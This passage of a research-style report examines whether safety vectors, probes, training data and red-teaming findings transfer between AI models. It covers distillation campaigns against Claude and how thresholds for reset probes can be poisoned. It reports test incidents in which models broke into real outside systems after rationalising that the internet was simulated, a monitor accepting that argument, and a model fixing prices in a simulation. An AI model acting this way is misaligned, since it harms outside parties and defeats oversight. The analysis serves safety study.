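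The transferred vectors usually did better than random ones. In the image generator Flux1-Schnell, a vector from the language model Llama 3.1 8B cut unsafe images from 30.7 to 11.0 percent. A vector built in the generator itself, using harmful examples, cut them to 8.5 percent. Both the prompt and the language model deal in text, and the vector acts on the part of the generator that processes the prompt, so the jump from text to images is smaller than it sounds.

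Bonás and colleagues tried the largest jump in size, from 8 to 70 billion parameters. They studied tool calls, in which a model uses external software, and estimated a direction associated with harmful calls, such as rejecting job applicants because they went to public school. Adding the direction should make harmful calls more common, and subtracting it should make them less common. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses with a harmful call.

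| Model pair | Adding the transferred direction | Adding a direction built in the larger model | Subtracting the transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The transferred direction was far stronger than the larger model's own in Qwen and far weaker in Llama. Part of the gap in Llama may be due to the settings, since the team applied the model's own direction at twice the strength. A more serious problem with the Llama result is that adding a meaningless direction, computed from shuffled labels, raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the real transferred direction did. The reduction in the last column is also uncertain, ranging from 12 to 39 points depending on which AI model judged the responses.

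Less work covers transfer between model families. According to Poppi and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues had already moved safety interventions between language models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). These included vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). That work linked one layer in one model to one layer in another.

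Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead reconstruct the activations at each layer of one model from a weighted mix of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. They tested all 42 source-target pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their map reproduced activations better than simpler maps, especially between families. It did much worse when each target layer could use only one source layer.

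The transferred probes were still weak. Sudakov and colleagues moved a probe that detects when a model is getting a trivia question wrong. It scored 0.66 to 0.69, depending on which model was larger, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best simpler maps scored 0.65 to 0.66. A score of 0.69 means the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one about two times in three, which would be poor for a safeguard.

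### Why a competitor cannot fit the map

All of these maps require activations from both models on the same prompts, and closed developers such as Anthropic do not share their models' activations. Sudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for open models or for a closed model's own provider. An outsider who could read Claude's activations at will would probably have stolen Claude already, which would be a much greater loss than the probe.

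The owner could remove this barrier by running an agreed list of harmless prompts through its model and handing over the activations along with the probe. The recipient would still have to test its own model. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer and strength of each intervention by testing the larger model itself, including on harmful requests.

There is also little evidence about the models competitors would care about most. The largest model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. The transferred probes sorted ordinary text or detected wrong answers, which is easier than stopping people who try to evade them.

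### The owner has to rebuild too

A company faces a milder version of the same problem every time it updates its own model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, changed the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new versions. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely rarely harmed the probes much. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, harmed them far more. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54 percent of the probes lost at least 0.05 on the same scale, and about one in seven fell below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones were the most stable.

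Most of the information was still in the updated models but was represented differently. When Duan retrained a sample of probes on those models, they typically recovered 98 percent of the lost score. Duan also tried an easier repair, fitting a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's using unlabelled prompts. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, although the standard was lenient. A probe passed if it regained half of its lost score or rose above 0.70.

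This is much the same technique that a rival cannot use on Claude. The owner can use it because it has both versions of the model.

Duan's main measure shows only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A safeguard also needs a threshold, and an update can make the threshold wrong without changing the ranking. If an update adds 1 to every score, harmful prompts still score higher, but more of the harmless ones exceed the threshold.

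Shire and Kim (2026) tested for this failure in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each probe to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests covering 16 public updates. In ten tests, the probe then flagged at least twice as many harmless prompts as before, and in one it flagged less than half as many. None of the 18 would have been a cause for concern under Duan's criteria.

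The failures could be large, whether the probe raised more false alarms or missed more harmful prompts. When the open model Mistral-7B went from its raw version to its chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. When the chat version went from v0.1 to v0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. In a cascade like Anthropic's, a jump in false alarms would send far more traffic to the classifier that uses more compute, while a fall in detection would let attacks through without further checking.

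These figures probably overstate the risk from a routine update. Eight of the ten rises in false alarms came from nine tests in which most models went from a raw version to a chat version, which is a big change. Three thresholds failed in the other nine tests, which mostly covered new releases and later training stages of chat models. Shire and Kim also assume that the company keeps using its old probe, but a careful company would refit it for each release.

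Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1 percent in all nine tests in the first group. Mapping the activations back, as Duan recommends, was less reliable. It left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one type of map and in 13 of 27 with another.

But the reset is easy to sabotage. When Shire and Kim put ten well-chosen harmful prompts into a stored set of 1,000, the reset probe caught fewer than 2 percent of harmful prompts. A company therefore has to protect its stored prompts. It also needs labelled harmful prompts, because it can't use harmless ones to measure how many attacks the probe still catches.

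The procedure for rebuilding a probe carries over from one model to the next. It includes the labelled examples, the training code, the trusted prompts for setting thresholds and the tests that show whether the new probe is good enough. The probe's weights go out of date with the model, so they give their owner little lasting advantage.

How hard the procedure is to copy depends on the safeguard. It is easy to copy for a refusal vector. Abu Shairah and colleagues used a single pair of prompts to raise Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 89.8 to 99.1 percent, and 50 pairs raised it only to 99.5. By Mansfield's measure, a rival would spend nearly as much as the original developer, but both would spend little. A misuse probe is far more expensive to replace, because the rival needs thousands of labelled examples and people to try to break the probe.

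## Safety training data and what a model's outputs give away

Developers use labelled examples to train both the model and its probes. The model learns from these examples which requests to refuse and how to handle the ones it answers. A rival that lacks a company's examples can find or make others. The rival can also question the company's finished model and train on the replies, which is called distillation.

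### Substitutes for private data

Developers mainly use four kinds of data to make a model behave safely, and each has a substitute.

| Data | What a rival could use instead | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference judgments, in which people pick the better of two replies | Public preference datasets, or a strong model as the judge | The company's own instructions to its judges |
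| Examples of refusal and compliance | Examples that the rival's own model writes | Borderline cases that experts have checked |
| Synthetic data generated from written rules | Published rules and a capable model | Unpublished rules for the most dangerous topics |
| User traffic | Public chat logs, or the rival's own users | Recent attempts to misuse a leading model |

Public preference data can work very well or very badly, depending on how a developer trains on it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two small open models in two ways on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human judgments about safe and unsafe replies. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a given reply. In preference optimisation, it learns to make the better of two replies more likely and the worse one less likely. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests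 from HarmBench, a standard test, and how well it did on exam questions.

| Model | Safety training | Complied with harmful requests | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21.0% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Preference optimisation | 7.0% | 56.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 9.0% | 62.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 64.5% | 36.6% |
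| Granite-4.1-8B | Preference optimisation | 0.5% | 61.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models far more willing to help with harmful requests. Their exam scores also fell, so the training seems to have damaged them in general, and a more careful run might have gone better. Anyone can download the dataset, but they still have to work out how to train on it. A rival that tried only supervised fine-tuning would probably have decided that the dataset was useless.

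Examples of refusal are easier to replace. Abu Shairah and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts to build a working refusal vector. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, can also generate its own safety data using a method described in *ThinkSafe* (2026). When the researchers instead had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, learn from each other's data, the models lost some reasoning ability. A company's private refusal examples may therefore be less useful to a rival than examples from the rival's own model.

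A developer can also pay to use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one. Tang and Yen had Claude Fable 5 write 22 short scenarios, each with one ending that accepts harm to people and one that avoids it. They trained the open model Qwen3-32B towards the endings that avoid harm, then tested it on simulated business decisions in which reaching a goal would risk hurting someone. It avoided the harm in 56.3 percent of cases, up from 50.6 percent. Training towards the harmful endings had a much larger effect, cutting the figure to 24.9 percent.

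The written rules are increasingly public as well. In 2025 OpenAI put its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, in the public domain. Anthropic did the same in January 2026 with Claude's constitution, which covers the model's general behaviour and is not the set of classifier rules of the same name. Free classifiers can help a rival check the examples it generates from such rules. Tang and Yen checked their own training data with two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, also free, apply whatever written policy a developer gives them.

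Synthetic data has probably removed most of the advantage of holding private data for training ordinary refusals. It helps less with new kinds of misuse, because a model that writes examples from rules mostly covers the harms those rules describe.

New kinds of misuse tend to show up first in user traffic. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list what only AI companies can see, including user logs, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. They describe the public chat logs as old or too heavily aggregated. But they are concerned with independent researchers, and a competitor with a popular product has its own logs and incidents.

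A competitor may also obtain other companies' traffic. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a service that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, set up the service, although it offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax uses it to collect conversations for training. If so, MiniMax gets real users' requests and a competitor's replies, but it still would not learn which accounts Anthropic had banned for misuse, or why.

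### The campaigns to copy Claude

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. By the company's count, they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

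| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers against set criteria, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use and coordination of tools |

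Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaigns, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Larger accusations followed. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that by September, the company was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

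The NSA, CISA and the FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026. They say the companies took capabilities from American models in areas including legal work, writing, mathematics and software engineering, but they don't list refusals or other safety behaviour. The agencies were writing about lost capabilities, so they may not have looked for safety behaviour. Some of their dates also look wrong. For example, they say DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, but that model came out in September 2025.

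In its February post, Anthropic claimed that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since the copies compete with Claude and it cites the campaigns to argue for chip export controls. The post includes no safety test results for any of the three developers' models.

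In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that distilled models have in practice been released "without proportionally robust safeguards". That could be true simply because their developers spent little on safety, not because they copied another model. The February claim, by contrast, is about how copying itself affects safety, which researchers can test on open models.

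### What harmless answers do to refusals

A competitor that trains a model on Claude's outputs to copy its coding ability has no reason to ask Claude how to make nerve agents, so the training data will contain few refusals. Three studies help show how such training affects the model's safety.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied Meditron-7B, an open medical model, using only its answers. They sent it 48,000 medical questions from public datasets and used 25,000 of the harmless question-and-answer pairs to train a student model built on Llama 3 8B. The whole process cost about $12. They tested the models on 50 hand-written harmful requests, such as one for a fake prescription. The student gave unsafe answers to 86 percent, compared with 66 percent for Meditron and 46 percent for Llama before the training.

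Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers while safety collapses, but Meditron failed two-thirds of the tests, so it had little safety to pass on. The rise from 46 to 86 percent matters more because it shows that the student lost much of the safety it started with. It is unclear whether Meditron's answers caused this loss or training on any medical answers would have had the same effect.

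*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these two explanations. The researchers distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller "student" models from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. Some students trained on plain text and others on text in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's and the model's turns begin. The researchers also trained students on the same instructions and reference answers without a teacher. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from two tests that each student complied with.

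| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
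| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

In half of the rows, training without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation. Llama's HarmBench result is the clearest exception. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on any harmless material, and it could also affect a developer that never copied another developer's model.

Gemma lost little safety when only the teacher or only the student used the chat template. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 16.9 or 18.3 percent, compared with 51.4 percent when both used it. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's use of the template is the main cause, but their figures suggest that the combination matters more, since the student's use alone did little harm. A developer could easily leave a detail like this out of a paper.

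The largest reported loss of safety comes from reasoning models. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared models that had learned from stronger reasoning teachers with ordinary chat models from the same families. On a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, the safety score fell from 80 to 20 percent. Other results were mixed:

| Measure | Ordinary chat models | Distilled reasoning models |
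|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies under neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples that encourage leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |

Calling the distilled models "less safe" is too simple, because they protected personal data better and refused far more harmless ethics questions. The comparison is also flawed because DeepSeek built at least one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from a raw mathematics model rather than a chat model. Some of the missing safety is therefore due to training that model never had.

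All of these student models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The studies support a narrow version of Anthropic's claim, that a copier who trains only on harmless answers and does no other safety work will probably produce a model that refuses too few harmful requests.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless answers can also pass on a model's traits, as *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed. A teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then tends to pick up the trait. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding. If safety transferred this way, a competitor could copy some of Claude's caution by training on answers that have nothing to do with safety.

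Whether a student model picks up a trait from its teacher's outputs depends heavily on whether the two started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the teacher's internal states, called a steering vector, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student can predict those numbers better by shifting its own internal states in the same direction, so training pushes it that way. This works only if the direction means the same thing in both models, and a rival that tries to reuse a probe faces the same problem.

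The study tested the idea on two versions of the open model OLMo 3, one for chat and one for reasoning. Steering either version with the other's direction made its own trait-influenced text easier to predict, even when that text was only numbers. Directions from an unrelated model family did not reliably help.

König and colleagues measured how much lost safety passes from teacher to student. They weakened a teacher's refusals with a steering vector, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the answers. They then tried 100 jailbreak prompts on both and calculated the share of the damage that had passed on:

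*τ* = (*S* − *S*₀) / (*T* − *T*₀)

Here *T* is the share of jailbreak prompts that worked on the weakened teacher, and *S* is the share that worked on its student. *T*₀ and *S*₀ are the same shares for an unweakened teacher and its student. A result of 0 means none of the weakening passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did.

| Steering strength | Llama 2 7B teacher | Llama 2 7B student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Qwen2.5 7B student |
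|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

For Qwen at the strongest setting, *τ* is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or about 0.61. Llama's students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, and even then *τ* reached only 0.32. König and colleagues note that they did not try a random steering direction, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any direction. In the first row, students that learned from an unweakened copy of themselves lost almost no safety, unlike most of the students that Budathoki and colleagues trained in the chat format.

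These figures apply to a company distilling its own model, or to someone building on the same open model as the teacher. The effect is much weaker for a competitor copying Claude, because the competitor has a different base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model to love cats, had it write a million number sequences, and trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. The Llama student had not named the cat once in 1,000 answers before training, so some of the preference did transfer.

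*Beyond Owls* (2026) found no measurable transfer of a skill between different base models. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and students were trained on its answers. A student from the same base model improved its accuracy at counting letters from about 27 to 59.8 percent. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for one trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Nemotron could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9 percent when the researchers trained it on letter counting directly.

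Tang and Yen found a stronger effect between model families when they used ordinary worked answers instead of numbers. They made one version of Qwen3-32B more willing to accept harm and another more careful to avoid it. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly, and the answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often students later avoided harm in the simulated business decisions.

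| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite is an IBM model, so the teacher's attitude to harm had passed to another company's model. A third student, from the French company Mistral, showed the same pattern. The effect was weaker when a Mistral model was the teacher, and almost absent in Granite. Students of the careful Qwen teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned was general caution.

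The signal is hard to spot or remove. The careful and careless teachers would have chosen different next words at about 2 percent of positions in the text, and these were often ordinary words such as "how" or "hold". Leaving these positions out of the training narrowed the gap between Granite's two students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and between Qwen's from 27.7 to 19.6. A gap also remained after another model paraphrased the answers.

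The students' willingness to refuse harmful requests showed no consistent link to their teacher. The experiment cannot rule out that refusals transfer in the same way, because the two Qwen teachers refused almost equally often and so had little difference to pass on. It does suggest that a copy of Claude could inherit some of Claude's judgment about harm even if the copier only wanted Claude's answers to science questions.

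### What a copier cannot get, and what it does not ask for

The probe, the larger classifier and the account bans act on Claude's conversations from outside the model, so distillation cannot copy them. A competitor may notice that a reply was blocked, but it cannot get the classifier itself from that reply. It could try to train its own classifier on which requests get blocked, but it would have to send a great many dangerous requests to learn where the limits are.

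Anthropic also hides Claude's internal reasoning. Claude now summarises it before responding, and the company encrypts the original. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the October post, gives Anthropic's figures for the effect. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Anthropic says its newer defences have cut the amount of data that copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, and it shares signs of copying campaigns with other developers. These measures are meant to protect capabilities, but they also hide any reasoning about why Claude refuses a request.

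Developers can deliberately copy a model's refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that uses a steering vector to make a teacher model refuse almost everything, then trains student models on the teacher's safety signal. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but none of the students learned to over-refuse in this way.

The choice of teacher matters more when the student learns to reason about safety before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. But a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters lost 48 to 57 percent of its general usefulness after learning from the reasoning of a weaker model with 1.5 billion.

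DeepSeek's campaign suggests that copiers could copy Claude's safety behaviour if they wanted to. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which is one way to replace human preference judgments. The same two techniques would work for training a model to refuse to help with weapons, though Anthropic reports no sign that DeepSeek used them for that.

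Anthropic's February claim is therefore right about safeguards outside the model but too strong about the model's own behaviour. A copier that leaves out refusals can restore many of them without querying Claude again. Tang and Yen took two models that had just learned from a larger model's ordinary answers and trained them on public preference data. This preference optimisation cut their compliance with harmful requests to 7 percent and 0.5 percent. Those results come from a standard set of harmful requests, but people determined to break a model try many more approaches, and a developer has to find out which ones work.

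## Red-teaming findings

A complete red-teaming finding includes the failure, the conditions that produce it, its severity, the fix, and a retest to see whether the fix worked. A rival that hears only about the failure knows roughly where to look, but not whether its own model fails in the same way or what to do if it does.

### What a finding consists of

In September 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually full account of a failure by Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. The task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was wrongly told that it had no internet access, and it attacked real systems outside the exercise.

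| Part | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model explained away signs that it was on the real internet and kept taking harmful actions |
| Conditions | A prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on where to search, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off |
| Severity | Malicious software ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database; no sign of concealment or of goals beyond the task |
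| Fix | More alignment training, new tests before release, closer monitoring, stricter requirements for outside testers |
| Retest | Severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of simulated reruns with Mythos 5, and about 30 percent with two newer models |

Anthropic ran many experiments to work out the conditions under which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. It restarted the model from points in the original run, changed what the model saw, and checked whether it behaved differently. At one of these points, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time either way. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90 percent of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent if the model had taken three more turns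 since. A rival could use the reminder result when designing its own safeguards, and could not have guessed it just from knowing that Mythos 5 attacked real systems.

Anthropic is less sure about the fix. It searched the model's training for a root cause and found none, although more alignment training reduced this kind of biased reasoning on a separate test. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The retest is also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the retest.

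Developers publish much less than this in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. A card typically describes a failure and may say how often it happened. Earlier cards disclosed, for example, that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a business simulation after rationalizing the decision. Anthropic now regards such cases as milder forms of what Mythos 5 did. But it says its testing before release gave no warning of anything this severe, so rivals could not have got that warning from the cards.

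Even the published rates can be hard to compare. Yellow's *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* describes a comparison of what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed in 2026 about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. No two companies measured the same thing. Anthropic reported that test attacks hijacked its browser agent in 31 percent of scenarios before safeguards were applied, but a competitor that measured 20 percent on its own test could not tell whether its agent was safer.

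Some findings are missing because nobody looked for them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most scored close to zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, a category that includes open-ended red-teaming. The scores cover only commitments, so some companies may do more than they have promised. Anthropic's own blind spot arose because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits.

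### How far a finding carries

A red-teaming finding may reflect a fault in one model, in many models trained in similar ways, or in the test setup. Where the fault lies largely determines how useful the finding is to anyone else.

Several Claude models, including Mythos 5, reached the internet in exercises from the same testing company, but they did not all fail in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. An internal research model at first concluded the same, then realised its mistake and stopped, but it carried on in most reruns. A fix for one of these models might do little for another, even though both come from Anthropic.

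A fault in one model matters only while people use that model. Retraining can remove the fault or change what triggers it, so a detailed description goes out of date. Anthropic seems to give findings about its older models less attention for this reason. In August it found a fourth case, in which an early Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January 2026. By September it had not studied this case as closely as the other three, partly because the discovery was so recent and partly because the model was old and had been trained quite differently.

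Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release checks and can reuse it on every later Claude model. A competitor could write a similar exercise from the published description, but it would have to run the exercise on its own model to learn anything about that model.

Findings about faults that many models share are useful to more developers. In all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, reminders became less effective as the model continued its task. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events that went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. These events could reflect a shared tendency to pursue a task too single-mindedly. But the institute had not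 explained how the models could and could not use the internet, and it considers this a possible cause.

A fault in a test setup affects every developer that uses the setup, whatever model it tests, but can be quick to repair. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that the chief executive of Irregular, which built the Claude exercises, said the company corrected its error the same day. The lessons remain useful after the repair: checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs while it runs, and telling the model which systems it may attack.

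### The disclosure dilemma

The details that let a rival reproduce a weakness also let an attacker exploit it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside testers with deep access could learn ways around a company's safeguards, and that this knowledge would help adversaries if it leaked. A company therefore has good reason to disclose that a weakness exists but withhold the exact conditions that produce it, which are what a rival needs most.

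The red-teaming findings that are safest to publish tend to be the least useful to other developers. If a weakness affects most models, a developer that repairs its own model and then publishes the details protects its own users but exposes users of other models until their developers repair them too. If the weakness affects only its own model, the developer can publish safely after the repair, but its rivals learn little.

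| Where the fault lies | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Low | High until the developer fixes it |
| Many similar models | High | High until every developer fixes it |
| The test setup | High for anyone with the same setup | Low, since outsiders rarely have access to the tests |

Companies can ease the dilemma by telling some people more than others. Anthropic publishes case studies of how people have misused Claude, and says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

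Know-how can also spread by accident. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers could carry tacit knowledge from one to another. They treat this as a risk to intellectual property and security, to be managed with measures such as non-disclosure agreements and strict limits on access. It could also benefit safety, because an experienced evaluator may bring a developer know-how that is missing from published papers. More effective safeguards against leaks would also limit the spread of this know-how.

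### The summer of 2026

Developers can disclose faults in a test setup with little risk of helping attackers, so the events of summer 2026 help show how they share findings when that risk is not the main concern. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had entered real outside systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar case.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident in which models under test had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the disclosure prompted the company to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, all in exercises from Irregular. It notified Irregular on 27 July. Neither company had known about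 the open internet connection before the search.

Irregular then passed the news to other developers. On 29 July, it told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models and about related incidents at other developers. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the relevant developers in late July.

| Developer | When the incidents happened | How the developer learned of them | When the public learned |
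|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July; September for the fourth |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular, late July | 18 September |

Meta's date comes from ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), which reports that a spokesperson confirmed the incident that Wednesday. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) dates all the incidents to May and says Irregular informed all four developers. Anthropic contradicts both points, reporting that its incidents began earlier and that it informed Irregular.

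OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, the only time in this chain that one company's disclosure led another to look. Anthropic's discovery then reached OpenAI, Meta and Google through the supplier they all used, so this was one discovery that spread. SecureWorld's early report, *Second Lab, Same Failure*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as having found the same kind of failure independently, but Anthropic's search was not independent. The failures also differed, because OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment, while Claude's route to the internet was already open. The closest thing to a separate discovery came from the AI Security Institute, whose security monitoring picked up the activity in its own test on 28 July.

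News of the incidents spread faster among the companies than to the public. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, but Google's confirmation came 50 days after Anthropic's post. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* notes that Google made no announcement when Irregular informed it, and that The Wall Street Journal broke the story. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected, though Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

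Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company timed its post so that it and some of the others involved could complete their disclosures. That is a reason to wait, but it has little to do with keeping information from attackers. The delay probably did little harm to other developers' test security, because Anthropic had publicly described the faulty setup on 30 July, but it did hide evidence about Gemini's behaviour. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. This would be a useful comparison with Claude, but Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved.

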